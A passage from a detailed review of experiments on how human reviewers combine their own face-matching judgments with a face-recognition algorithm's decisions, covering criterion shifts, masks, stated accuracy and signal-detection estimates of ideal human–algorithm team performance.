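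Sorting by the word on the label avoids this problem. When the label read "same", the students who checked each pair accepted 85 percent of the match pairs and 52 percent of the mismatch pairs. When it read "different", they accepted 66 percent of the match pairs and 30 percent of the mismatch pairs. Here are the resulting values for both instructions.

| Instruction | *d′*, "same" | *d′*, "different" | *d′*, "unresolved" | Criterion shift between "same" and "different" |
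|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| Check each pair | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.60 |

The criterion shift more than doubled when the students took the labels into account, but *d′* changed much less. These values come from group averages and very few mismatch pairs, so the small differences in *d′* may not be meaningful.

The criterion explanation fits the data better, but the data are stronger evidence against a large loss of attention than against a small one. If the volunteers in the study by Howard and colleagues had copied the label without looking at the faces on 7 of every 100 pairs, and judged the rest as well as the group without labels did, their acceptance rate for both kinds of pair would have been 7 percentage points higher under "same person" than under "different people". The observed differences were 6 and 8 points. Their *d′* would have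 fallen from 1.39 to about 1.3, and the study could easily have missed a drop of that size because its confidence intervals were about 0.3 wide. The volunteers also had no time limit, and a reviewer with a queue might be more tempted to look only at the label.

If only the criterion changes, telling reviewers to look harder will probably not make their judgments independent of the algorithm's, because they are already looking at the faces.

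### Stronger influence when faces wear masks

A label should matter more when the faces give the reviewer less information. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* by digitally adding a plain grey mask to one face in each pair. They used the same rating scale and much the same task as in the 2020 study, and the labels were again correct half the time.

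Of the 150 participants in Barragan and colleagues' first study, 49 saw bare faces without labels, 51 saw bare faces with labels, and 50 saw masked faces with labels. The second study, with 497 participants, tested whether telling people how accurate the algorithm was would weaken the algorithm's influence. The researchers told 162 participants that it was correct 65 percent of the time and 172 that it was correct 95 percent of the time, and printed the figure beside every pair as a reminder. Both groups judged masked faces. The other 163 participants saw bare faces without labels.

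| Faces and stated accuracy of the algorithm | Match pairs accepted with "different" / "same" label | Mismatch pairs accepted with "different" / "same" label | Criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare faces, none stated | 75% / 82% | 16% / 21% | 0.21 |
| Masked faces, none stated | 52% / 59% | 13% / 33% | 0.45 |
| Masked faces, 65% | 59% / 66% | 24% / 29% | 0.16 |
| Masked faces, 95% | 61% / 67% | 21% / 32% | 0.25 |

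In the first study, masks lowered accuracy from about 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent, and more than doubled the criterion shift. Most of that increase came from mismatch pairs. People accepted 13 percent of these when the label read "different people" and 33 percent when it read "same person". A border agency would most want an officer to catch the impostors an algorithm had let through, but in these cases the algorithm's mistake made people much more likely to accept the impostor too.

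The participants did not seem to notice that they were doing worse when the faces wore masks. With or without masks, their ratings averaged 1.88 steps from "not sure". An officer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how much her answer depends on the faces and how much on the label.

With masked faces, *d′* was 1.19 with the label "different people" and 0.67 with the label "same person". The confidence intervals overlap, and nobody in the study judged masked faces without labels, so there is no unaided *d′* to compare with either figure. The difference is therefore not good evidence that reviewers lost attention.

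In the second study, the shift was only 0.16 for people who believed the algorithm was 65 percent accurate and 0.25 for those who believed it was 95 percent accurate. Barragan and colleagues conclude that making reviewers aware of the algorithm's errors reduces the influence of its decisions, and they suggest covering these errors in training. They may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than these figures make it seem. The 0.45 shift comes from a separate study with different people, and Barragan and colleagues report a significant difference from it only for the 65 percent group. The difference in rating shifts between the 65 and 95 percent groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The information also didn't make either group noticeably more accurate, and both were correct on 67 to 70 percent of pairs.

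It is also unclear whether an agency should want less influence. The stated accuracies were fictitious, and any reliance on labels that are right half the time is too much. However, participants generally believed the figures, even after judging all the pairs. Those who thought they had a 95 percent accurate algorithm rejected 33 percent of the match pairs that it had labelled "same person". If the figure had been true, they could have been right 95 percent of the time by copying every label, so a shift of 0.25 would have been much too small.

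### Why the studies cannot settle whether review helps

The algorithms these researchers invented were too inaccurate for any agency to buy. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were right 75 percent of the time, excluding the unresolved pairs. Carragher and Hancock contrast such figures with the standard of the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, which requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1 percent of impostors and reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine travellers. They also point out that people tend to rely less on an inaccurate aid. A good algorithm could therefore influence reviewers more than the labels in these studies did.

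The researchers also assigned wrong labels without regard to how difficult each pair was. This is the right way to measure influence, because it lets them compare answers to the same pair under opposite labels. But a real algorithm's errors fall near its threshold, and Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that modern commercial algorithms would have made no errors on any of their pairs. Some of the wrong labels must have been on pairs that most people find easy, and reviewers would correct those more often than a real algorithm's false match between two lookalikes. These obvious errors may also have made people more suspicious of the correct labels.

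Neither Fysh and Bindemann (2018) nor Howard and colleagues (2020) tested the same people with and without labels. In the 2018 study, the closest thing to an unaided baseline is students' accuracy on the unresolved pairs, which they judged in between labelled pairs and with a yellow warning on the screen. The 2020 study had a separate group that saw no labels. Either baseline gives a rough idea of how well people do alone on average, but not how much any one person gains or loses by seeing the algorithm's decision.

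The labels' low accuracy is the main obstacle to comparing the team with the algorithm. In the 2020 study, the volunteers who saw labels were right on about 74 percent of pairs, while the labels were right on 50 percent. The team easily beat the "algorithm", but the same volunteers would have done so without seeing the labels.

The students who checked each pair for Fysh and Bindemann also did somewhat better than the labels they saw. Across match and mismatch pairs combined, they corrected about 65 percent of the wrong labels and overruled about 16 percent of the correct ones, so they were about four times as likely to overrule a wrong label as a correct one. When an algorithm is 75 percent accurate, review improves accuracy if that ratio is above 3. Review therefore raised accuracy on the pairs labelled "same" or "different" from 75 to 79 percent. The same behaviour would have made almost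 no difference with an algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time, and would have lowered accuracy to 83 percent with one that was right 95 percent of the time.

But people would probably behave differently with a better algorithm. When Fysh and Bindemann showed students only correct and unresolved labels and told them how they were doing, the students accepted nearly all the correct "same" labels. They then did badly when wrong labels appeared. With an accurate algorithm, reviewers could thus introduce fewer errors but also correct fewer, and nobody can calculate the net effect from experiments with inaccurate labels. Measuring it requires an experiment with an accurate algorithm, like those of Carragher and Hancock.

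## Reviewed decisions compared with the algorithm alone

Carragher and Hancock had each participant judge pairs of faces alone and then with the help of a simulated algorithm, which in most cases was right on more than 90 percent of pairs. With every accurate algorithm they tried, participants were on average more accurate than they had been alone, but less accurate than the algorithm by itself.

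Carragher and Hancock preregistered all five experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Their paper appeared online in 2022 and in print in May 2023, so later researchers often cite it as a 2023 paper.

### How the experiments worked

The final samples totalled 608 adults living in the UK. Carragher and Hancock recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research, and paid each of them £2.50 for a task that took about 18 minutes.

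Participants judged the first half of the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, 84 pairs, on their own. In the second half, a line below the question read "Computer says:" followed by "same" or "different", and the faces stayed on the screen until participants gave their own answer. The order of the two sets of 84 pairs varied between participants.

A control group did the same task with the computer always "offline". If practice alone made people better, this group would have improved too, but its accuracy never changed by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

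Except in Experiment 2b, participants knew exactly how accurate the computer was before they started and were reminded before the second half. Carragher and Hancock also told them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. To catch inattentive participants, they added two pairs of famous people who look nothing alike, such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The computer was "offline" for the famous pair in the second half, so nobody could get it right by copying the computer's answer.

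The simulated algorithm followed the decisions of a neural network from the University of Surrey. Since that network made no errors on the test, Carragher and Hancock added some by reversing its decisions on the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to its threshold. In the first experiment, they reversed its decisions on one match pair and one mismatch pair in each half, so the simulated algorithm was right on 82 of the 84 pairs in each half, or 97.6 percent.

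The real network never made these errors. Carragher and Hancock explain that the test uses fairly good frontal photographs, on which many leading algorithms make almost no errors. They accept that genuine errors would have been more realistic and suggest that future researchers use harder, low-quality images to get them.

Later researchers used the decisions of real algorithms. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran FaceNet, a freely available neural network from 2015, on 200 pairs of closely cropped greyscale photographs of men. FaceNet was right on 92.9 percent of the pairs it could process and made 14 errors, eight on match pairs and six on mismatch pairs. People who saw its decisions did not outperform it on average, although some individuals did. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence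 face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed people the actual responses of a highly accurate system. According to Kokje and colleagues, they did not outperform the algorithm either.

So invented errors probably don't explain why Carragher and Hancock found no collaborative gain. But FaceNet is also a limited test. Eleven of its 14 errors were on Arab faces, which made up only half of the pairs, and the participants in the first experiment were students at German universities. If most of these students were White, the other-race effect could have made those errors especially hard to notice.

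### Aided accuracy in the five experiments

The table gives the share of correct answers. Experiment 3 used two algorithms, one that made errors on easy pairs and one that made errors on hard pairs. The shortfall is the difference between aided accuracy and the algorithm's accuracy, in whole percentage points.

| Experiment | What was new | Unaided | Aided | Algorithm alone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
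| 1a | "Same" or "different" only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 14 |
| 1b | Similarity score added | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 11 |
| 2a | Less accurate algorithm | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 9 |
| 2b | Algorithm's accuracy hidden | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 12 |
| 3, easy errors | Errors on pairs most people get right | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 8 |
| 3, hard errors | Errors on pairs people often get wrong | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 7 |

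Reviewers gained 7 to 10 points with the algorithm's help, a large improvement, but they would have gained 14 to 22 points by copying every displayed decision. By that measure, they achieved about 36 to 50 percent of the available improvement. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and called the collaboration highly inefficient.

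Aided accuracy also depended little on the algorithm's accuracy. The algorithm in Experiment 3 made eight errors in 84 pairs, four times as many as the one in Experiment 1a, but people scored about 83 percent with either. The gap between aided people and the algorithm alone was smaller in Experiment 3 mainly because the algorithm was worse. The experiments tested different groups of people, so the comparison is loose, but it supports Carragher and Hancock's view that a more accurate algorithm is unlikely to be enough to improve the accuracy of people and algorithm together.

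The experiments' main measure was sensitivity (*d′*) rather than accuracy. In Experiment 1a, people's average *d′* rose from 1.67 to 2.34 with the algorithm's help, while the algorithm's own was 3.96. In 1b, people's average rose from 1.63 to 2.52. The less accurate algorithm used in 2a and 2b had a *d′* of 2.93, and people helped by it reached 2.28 in 2a and 2.08 in 2b. The control groups' sensitivity did not change significantly in any experiment.

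This is compatible with the studies in which labels shifted people's criterion and left *d′* about the same, because Howard and colleagues used labels that were right only half the time. When labels are right 97.6 percent of the time, "same" nearly always appears on match pairs. A reviewer who needs less resemblance to answer "same" after seeing that label than after seeing "different" will therefore accept more match pairs and fewer mismatch pairs, which raises her overall *d′* even if she sees nothing new in the faces.

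A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the improvement. Suppose reviewers have an unaided *d′* of 1.67, no overall leaning toward either answer, and a criterion that shifts by 0.60 depending on the label, as it did for the students who checked each pair in Fysh and Bindemann's study. With a 97.6 percent accurate algorithm, their *d′* would rise to about 2.23, compared with the 2.34 that participants reached in Experiment 1a.

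### Match pairs, mismatch pairs and the mix between them

Carragher and Hancock also calculated how accuracy on each pair changed from the first half of Experiment 1a to the second. The averages below are in percentage points. The control group saw no decisions, so its column shows how accuracy on the same pairs changed without them.

| Type of pair and displayed decision | With the decision | Control group |
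|---|---|---|
| Match pairs, correct decision | +14.2 | +2.5 |
| Match pairs, wrong decision | −5.0 | +5.2 |
| Mismatch pairs, correct decision | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Mismatch pairs, wrong decision | −14.8 | −2.6 |

Correct decisions made people more accurate and wrong ones made them less accurate. The figures for wrong decisions come from only two pairs in each row, and accuracy on one of the two match pairs rose slightly despite its wrong label. Accuracy on one mismatch pair fell by 17 points even though its label was correct. Accuracy on pairs in the control group rose or fell by even more, so the result for any single pair is weak evidence.

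People gained much more from the algorithm on match pairs than on mismatch pairs. At first they leaned toward "different" and rejected many genuine pairs, which a display that read "same" could prevent. Over a long session, people also tend to drift toward answering "same", with or without an algorithm, which is why the control group got worse at spotting mismatches. In Experiment 2b, people with the accurate algorithm avoided this decline but did not improve on mismatch pairs. An agency that adds an algorithm to help its officers catch impostors may therefore find that it mostly helps them avoid delaying genuine travellers.

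Half the pairs in these experiments were mismatches, whereas nearly everyone at a border presents their own passport. Carragher and Hancock answer general doubts about realism by saying that they tested a simplified model of oversight, and that organisations will differ in how they arrange it. They wanted to know how seeing the algorithm's decision affects the final decision, not to reproduce any particular workplace.

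That reply is fair, but it leaves unknown how large the shortfall would be at a real border. If almost all pairs are genuine, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many genuine pairs the reviewer rejects. A reviewer as biased toward "different" as these participants would then do even worse compared with the algorithm. But people who rarely see an impostor may become biased toward "same" instead. Kokje and colleagues varied the proportion of mismatch pairs and found that it biased people's answers without affecting their overall performance. So there is little reason to think that a realistic mix would let reviewers improve on the algorithm, though it could easily change which kind of error they make.

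### How many correct decisions people overruled

In the second half of Experiment 1a, the algorithm was right on 82 of 84 pairs. Participants were right on 83.5 percent, or about 70 pairs, so they must have overruled about 12 to 14 of the algorithm's correct decisions.

The average participant overruled between 14.5 and 16.9 percent of the algorithm's 82 correct decisions. This range is calculated from the published averages, and Carragher and Hancock do not report it. The percentage is lowest if the participant corrected neither of the algorithm's two errors. In that case, all 70 of their correct answers came from pairs on which the algorithm was also right, and they overruled about 12 of its correct decisions. It is highest if they corrected both errors, because only about 68 of their correct answers then came from those 82 pairs, and they overruled about 14.

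A participant who corrected both of the algorithm's errors could have overruled at most two correct decisions and still matched its accuracy. The average participant overruled about 12 to 14 correct decisions.

The same arithmetic gives a rate of 11 to 14 percent for Experiment 1b. The ranges are wider for the other accurate algorithms because those algorithms made more errors, which people may or may not have corrected. Across these experiments, the lowest rate consistent with the results is about 8 percent, in Experiment 3, if people corrected no errors.

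Carragher and Hancock attribute the result to people missing many of the algorithm's errors and overruling many of its correct decisions. Both can prevent a collaborative gain, but only overruling correct decisions can make a team score lower than the algorithm. In Experiment 1a, correcting both of the algorithm's errors instead of neither would have added only 2.4 points to a participant's score, and the team scored 14 points below the algorithm. Training people to notice more of the algorithm's errors would have done little to close that gap unless it also stopped them from overruling correct decisions.

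To explain why people overruled an algorithm that they knew was 97.6 percent accurate, Carragher and Hancock point to research on automation in general, which suggests that people rely on a machine when they trust it highly and have little confidence in themselves. People can easily misjudge when to rely on a face-matching algorithm, because they have only moderate insight into their own ability with faces and may know little about how good algorithms have become.

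Participants seem to have given the algorithm more weight on difficult pairs. When the algorithm's decision was correct, accuracy tended to rise more on pairs that fewer people had got right without help, with a correlation of −0.70. Some of this would have happened anyway, because pairs with unusually low scores at first tend to score closer to average the next time, but the correlation in the control group was only −0.36. Hard pairs also leave more room for improvement, as Carragher and Hancock note, so the pattern doesn't prove that people deferred because they felt unsure.

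The instructions could also have contributed. Telling people to correct the computer when it is wrong may have encouraged them to look for errors, and Experiment 1a had only two in 84 pairs. Someone who overruled the computer only twice might not feel that she had done her job. The instruction is still reasonable, and an agency would give its officers the same one.

### Lay participants and low stakes

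The participants were ordinary people who earned £2.50 regardless of how well they did. Carragher and Hancock acknowledge that such people may take the task less seriously than professionals who use these systems every day. They add that professionals might rely on the algorithm more, because experience with an accurate machine can build trust in it.

They reply that many professionals are no better than average at matching faces, even with an incentive to do well. In one study they cite, passport officers were as accurate on average as untrained people, and individual officers scored from 57 to 95 percent. They add that lay people's performance matters in its own right, because more and more of them will have to judge these systems' decisions as the technology spreads.

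Professionals who review an algorithm's output have also been tested, although in one-to-many search. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates an algorithm had picked from a large database of passport photographs. Passport officers who used the system daily at work did no better than students, and with adult faces, participants made errors more than half the time. Specialist facial examiners, who have much more training, did about 20 percentage points better than both groups. So a trained examiner could do better than Carragher and Hancock's participants, but a passport officer might well not.

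Low stakes may not explain why people scored below the algorithm. The easiest way to get through the second half was to copy the algorithm's answers, and anyone who did so in Experiment 1a would have scored 97.6 percent. People who wanted to be paid for the least effort should have come closer to that score, but participants fell 14 points short of it. Random clicking would have lowered their scores, but it would also have lowered their unaided scores, which were between 74 and 78 percent, normal for a test of this kind.

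The objection about experience is stronger. After months of watching an algorithm get nearly everything right, an officer might overrule far fewer correct decisions than someone who has used it for ten minutes. Her accuracy would then approach the algorithm's. But to exceed it she would also have to catch the rare errors, and the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study did badly at this after a long run of correct labels. Carragher and Hancock call for research on people who use these systems at work, since their experiments can't show whether experience would prevent more mistakes than it caused.

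### Showing the similarity score

In Experiment 1b, the computer gave its similarity score as well as its decision, for example "0.75 (same)". Participants knew the threshold was 0.50. In theory, people can use a score's distance from the threshold to decide how much weight to give the algorithm on each pair.

Carragher and Hancock expected the scores to make things worse, because people might overrule more decisions near the threshold, most of which would be correct. Instead, accuracy rose by 10.4 points, compared with 8.0 points in Experiment 1a. However, the improvement in sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two experiments (*p* = 0.26). With about 50 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

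The scores in this experiment were about as useful for finding the algorithm's errors as scores could be. Carragher and Hancock made up the scores but kept the real network's ranking of the pairs. They gave the two wrong decisions scores of 0.45 and 0.55, while every correct decision had a score of 0.42 or lower, or 0.58 or higher. A participant who reversed only the two decisions nearest the threshold would have got every pair right without looking at the faces. Nobody told the participants this, and with only two errors in 84 pairs they had little chance of working it out. With real scores, many correct decisions fall close to the threshold, so reviewers would probably find it harder to use the scores to pick out errors.

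Later studies have found at most a slight benefit. Kokje and colleagues report that similarity ratings marginally improved people's overall performance and made them more certain of their answers, but did not help them reject wrong decisions, so the improvement must have come from pairs the algorithm got right. Kokje and colleagues also describe a comparison by Mueller and colleagues, in which people performed no better with ratings than with a plain "same" or "different", although their responses were more biased with the plain decision.

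An agency that shows its officers the score may get slightly more accurate decisions, mostly because officers will follow the algorithm a little more often when it is right. They probably won't catch more of its errors. Greater certainty could be a disadvantage if officers are just as certain when they accept a wrong decision.

### Hiding the accuracy, and an algorithm that was wrong almost half the time

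Carragher and Hancock next used two algorithms. The better one got six of 84 pairs wrong, making it 92.9 percent accurate. The worse one got 38 wrong and was 54.8 percent accurate, hardly better than chance. Participants in Experiment 2a knew these figures. In Experiment 2b, Carragher and Hancock told participants only that the computer would be correct on "most" trials, which was just about true of both algorithms.

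Telling people how accurate the algorithm was made no reliable difference. With the better algorithm, people gained 7.4 points when they knew its accuracy and 7.0 points when they did not. Carragher and Hancock had expected those who knew to gain more.

Kokje and colleagues varied the stated accuracy for each participant. In their first experiment, 94 people judged pairs of faces in four blocks. They had no help in one block and saw FaceNet's real decisions in the other three, where they were told that the algorithm was 95 percent accurate, that it was 70 percent accurate, or that its accuracy was unknown. Its true accuracy was about 93 percent throughout. People improved most when they were told its accuracy was unknown.

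One possible reason is that people who see an accuracy figure below 100 percent remember that some of the decisions are wrong, and are more inclined to look for the errors. An agency can't count on reviewers to follow an accurate algorithm just because they know how accurate it is. The participants in Experiment 1a knew that the algorithm was wrong on fewer than 3 percent of pairs, but still overruled about 15 percent of its correct decisions.

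The poor algorithm did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, although Carragher and Hancock had predicted that bad advice would. Accuracy went from 73.9 percent without the algorithm to 73.6 percent with it in Experiment 2a, and from 76.0 to 75.0 percent in Experiment 2b. Accuracy in each control group fell by slightly more than one percentage point. People using the algorithm were about 20 points more accurate than the algorithm alone, but this wasn't a result of collaboration, since they had done just as well on their own.

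Unlike people in 2a, those in 2b didn't know that the algorithm was nearly useless, so they couldn't have decided in advance to ignore it. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people can judge an algorithm's accuracy to some extent as they work with it, perhaps because they notice when it gets an easy pair wrong.

The poor algorithm may have influenced people less, but it could also have influenced them just as strongly without changing overall accuracy much, because gains on the pairs it got right could cancel losses on the pairs it got wrong. In Experiment 1a, after subtracting the changes in the control group, the algorithm's correct decisions raised people's accuracy by an average of about 9 points and its wrong ones lowered it by about 11. With the same influence, the poor algorithm, which was right on 54.8 percent of pairs and wrong on 45.2 percent, would have raised overall accuracy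 by about 4.8 points and lowered it by about 5.1. The net loss would have been about a quarter of a point, far too small for the experiment to detect.

This calculation is rough because the figure for wrong decisions comes from only four pairs. But it means that people as easily swayed as the participants in Experiment 1a could have produced the same overall score as people who ignored the algorithm. An agency shouldn't take the result as evidence that its officers would notice if their algorithm stopped working properly.

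### Errors that most people would catch

In all but the last experiment, the algorithm's errors were on pairs near its threshold, many of which are also hard for people. Reviewers might do better if the errors were obvious.

Carragher and Hancock tested this in Experiment 3 with two algorithms, each of which made eight errors in 84 pairs, four on match pairs and four on mismatch pairs. They used the unaided answers of 383 people in earlier experiments to choose which pairs each algorithm would get wrong. One algorithm was wrong only on the pairs that people had found easiest. At least 89 percent of people had answered each of these correctly, and average accuracy was about 96 percent. The other was wrong only on the hardest pairs, where average accuracy was about 45 percent.

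Carragher and Hancock predicted a collaborative gain for the algorithm with easy errors. If participants had caught its eight errors as often as people do when they judge those pairs without the algorithm, they would have corrected nearly all of them. If they had also left its other decisions unchanged, they would have been right on more than 99 percent of pairs.

Participants were right 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the algorithm. Those whose algorithm made hard errors scored almost the same, 83.1 percent.

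The shortfall for easy errors has the weakest statistical support of any in the five experiments. People scored 2.27 on sensitivity, the measure Carragher and Hancock had chosen in advance, and the algorithm scored 2.62. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.014), but the Bayes factor was only about 3, meaning the data were about three times as probable if there was a real difference as if there was none. The Bayes factor was over 9,000 for hard errors and in the hundreds of trillions for Experiment 1a.

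The evidence for the shortfall in accuracy is stronger. The shortfall was 7.6 points, which is more than four times the standard error of about 1.8 points implied by the published spread of scores. This too is a calculation from the published figures, not a test that Carragher and Hancock report. Accuracy and sensitivity can differ like this when people lean toward one answer. On average this group showed almost no leaning, but some individuals leaned strongly toward "same" and others toward "different". Such leanings would affect an agency's decisions, so accuracy is the better guide to what its reviewers would achieve.

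This group was also unusually small because Carragher and Hancock excluded 18 of the 56 people who had the algorithm with easy errors, compared with 8 of the 55 who had the one with hard errors. About half of the exclusions in the experiment were for a wrong answer to a question at the end about the participant's condition or the computer's stated accuracy. People who had just seen the computer fail on very easy pairs may have been more likely to misremember its stated accuracy. If so, the exclusions removed some of the most sceptical reviewers, who may have been the best at catching the algorithm's errors or the most likely to overturn its correct decisions.

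Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the computer gave the wrong answer. In the control group, accuracy on the same pairs changed by less than 3 points, so tiredness or chance alone can't explain the fall. Some people accepted an answer they would almost certainly have recognised as wrong from the photographs alone. The computer's wrong answers lowered accuracy even more on the hard pairs.

Sensitivity rose by 0.69 with the algorithm that made easy errors and by 0.46 with the one that made hard errors. Carragher and Hancock predicted a difference in this direction, but it wasn't significant (*p* = 0.17), and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the algorithm that made easy errors.

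The two groups' nearly equal accuracy is more puzzling. The people with easy errors must have corrected more of them, since those pairs were much easier and the wrong decisions swayed people less. They must therefore also have overruled more correct decisions. Perhaps seeing the computer make obvious errors led them to distrust it, as Fysh and Bindemann suspected their students did. But this group's correct decisions included those on the hardest pairs, where people are most likely to disagree with a correct answer, so they may have overruled more of them even without distrusting the computer.

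As in Experiment 1a, missed errors cannot account for the shortfall. If participants had corrected all eight easy errors, they could have overruled eight of the 76 correct decisions and still matched the algorithm. To score 82.9 percent, they would have had to overrule about 14.

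## How far teams fall short of the best possible combination

A reviewer who copies every decision the algorithm displays is exactly as accurate as the algorithm. But she also sees the faces, and her own impression of them carries some information even if she is less accurate than the algorithm. The best combination of her judgment and the algorithm's output should therefore be more accurate than the algorithm alone. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate how much more accurate, and compare real teams with that standard.

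### Weighing two opinions

As Howard and colleagues explain, the theory assumes that each pair of photographs gives the viewer an impression of similarity, which tends to be stronger for match pairs. If the impressions have a standard deviation of 1 for both match pairs and mismatch pairs, *d′* is the distance between the two averages. The same applies to an algorithm's similarity scores.

Suppose a team adds the reviewer's impression to the algorithm's. The distance between the averages is now the sum of the two *d′* values. The random variation grows as well, but by less, because independent errors often partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so equal weighting gives

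team *d′* = (reviewer's *d′* + algorithm's *d′*) / √2

The team can do better by giving more weight to the more accurate partner. The best weights are proportional to the two *d′* values, and this optimal weighting gives

team *d′* = √(reviewer's *d′*² + algorithm's *d′*²)

In Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1a, the average reviewer had an unaided *d′* of 1.67 and the algorithm had 3.96. Combining their judgments with equal weights would give 3.98, and with optimal weights 4.30. The reviewers who saw the algorithm's decisions reached 2.34.

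An ideal team, with a *d′* of 4.30 and no bias toward either answer, would be right on 98.4 percent of pairs, compared with 97.6 percent for the algorithm alone, a gain of less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the gap between the real teams and the ideal one is the amount by which the real teams scored below the algorithm.

Equal weighting can also make a team worse than its better partner. If the weaker partner's *d′* is *w* and the stronger partner's is *s*, the team beats the stronger partner only when (*w* + *s*)/√2 > *s*. This simplifies to *w* > (√2 − 1)*s*, so the weaker partner's *d′* must be more than about 41 percent of the stronger partner's. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* uses the same formula for pairs of people who share their confidence, and notes that these pairs beat their better member only if both members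 are similarly sensitive.

The average reviewer in Experiment 1a had 42 percent of the algorithm's *d′*, just enough for equal weighting to improve on the algorithm alone. In Experiment 1b the average reviewer's *d′* was 1.63, or 41.1 percent of the algorithm's, which was slightly too low, and equal weighting would have reduced the algorithm's 3.96 to 3.95. A reviewer working with a leading algorithm would need to be much more accurate. The best NIST error rates for visa and border photographs imply a *d′* of about 7.7, so equal weighting would help only if the reviewer's *d′* were above about 3.2, or roughly 95 percent accuracy on the same photographs. Real combinations of independent face judgments follow this pattern, and *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* reports that the benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy grew.

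### What the ideal figures assume

The formulas require the two partners' errors to be independent, but people and algorithms find some of the same pairs difficult. If the reviewer's impressions and the algorithm's scores had a correlation of 0.42 within each type of pair, the best weight for the average reviewer in Experiment 1a would be zero, so including her judgments would not improve the result. Carragher and Hancock's correlation of 0.56 for match pairs is higher, but it used the average accuracy of 383 people. Averaging removes much of the random variation in individual judgments, so the correlation for a single reviewer is probably lower. Still, 4.30 is best read as an upper limit.

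An ideal team must also know how accurate each partner is, and the reviewer needs to see the algorithm's score. Seeing only the decision gives the reviewer less information, because scores barely above the threshold and far above it both appear as "same".

The reviewer can still make good use of the algorithm's label by requiring less resemblance to call a pair a match when the label is "same", and more when it is "different". *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to a study of decision aids called *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives formulas for the best shift. When half the pairs are matches and the algorithm makes both kinds of error equally often, the reviewer should overrule a label only if the faces alone favour the other answer by more than the odds that the label is right. In Experiment 1a those odds were 41 to 1, which equals the break-even ratio.

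For the average reviewer, these formulas give a team *d′* of 3.99. An approximation in the same supplement gives 4.06, but it assumes that the algorithm's threshold also suits the team. At 3.99, an average reviewer who used the labels perfectly would add less than one correct decision per 1,000 pairs. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's Experiment 1a therefore had almost no chance of a collaborative gain unless they were much better than average at matching faces. Most could realistically hope only to equal the algorithm.

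### Seven rules a reviewer might follow

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with seven statistical models to find out how people combine their judgment with a machine's. Each model amounts to a rule that a reviewer might follow. The last column below shows the result of applying each rule to the averages from Experiment 1a, assuming that neither the person nor the machine leans toward one answer.

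| Rule | Name of the model | Team *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the algorithm's score and your own impression by how accurate each source is | Optimal weighting | 4.30 |
| Shift your criterion after each label by the ideal amount | Optimal contingent criterion | 3.99 |
| Give the score and your own impression equal weight | Uniform weighting | 3.98 |
| Let the more accurate partner decide every pair | Best decides | 3.96 |
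| When you disagree, follow the algorithm as often as it is right overall (here 97.6% of the time) | Probability matching | 3.82 |
| Answer "different" only if you both think so | No/no | 3.36 |
| When you disagree, toss a coin | Coin flip | 2.42 |

The observed 2.34 is slightly below the result for tossing a coin.

In 2024, Bartlett and colleagues, including Carragher and Hancock, made a more careful comparison by reanalysing all five experiments with a statistical method that estimates the sensitivity of individuals and groups together. They compared the results with models ranging from efficient to very inefficient, and the teams came closest to the most inefficient models.

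The results for accuracy are similar. A reviewer who tosses a coin whenever she disagrees with the algorithm will score exactly halfway between her own accuracy and the algorithm's, however much their errors overlap. In Experiment 1a, this halfway point was 86.6 percent, and participants scored 83.5 percent. With the algorithm that made easy errors in Experiment 3, participants scored 82.9 percent, which matched the halfway point. In the other four comparisons with accurate algorithms, they scored between 0.3 and 2.4 percentage points below it.

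Bartlett and McCarley's own participants did better than that, but they too fell short of the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or blue. The task was hard because the colours were split 52 to 48. A simulated aid was right 93 percent of the time, and participants knew this. They also practised with the aid on 50 images and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

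The aid raised their accuracy from about 84 or 85 percent to about 90 percent, roughly two-thirds of the improvement they would have got by copying its answers. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the equivalent figure was between 36 and 50 percent. Feedback and practice might explain part of this difference, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison.

In all three dot experiments, sensitivity was closest to the level expected from probability matching, clearly better than coin flipping and clearly worse than the ideal criterion shift. Participants in the third experiment did no better than probability matching even though they earned five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

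However, a rule can predict a team's overall sensitivity without describing what people do. Participants contradicted the aid much more often than they would have if they had deferred to it in 93 percent of disagreements. Their criterion shifted by about 1.3 between the two labels, roughly half the ideal amount. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that none of the seven models closely matched how people responded to the individual labels.

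### Too much reliance and too little at once

Reviewers in these experiments accept many of the algorithm's errors, which looks like too much reliance, and reject many of its correct decisions, which looks like too little. Researchers call these misuse and disuse. Hua and colleagues found both among people who knew the algorithm's true accuracy. Both follow if a reviewer gives every decision by the algorithm the same modest weight and cannot tell which ones are wrong.

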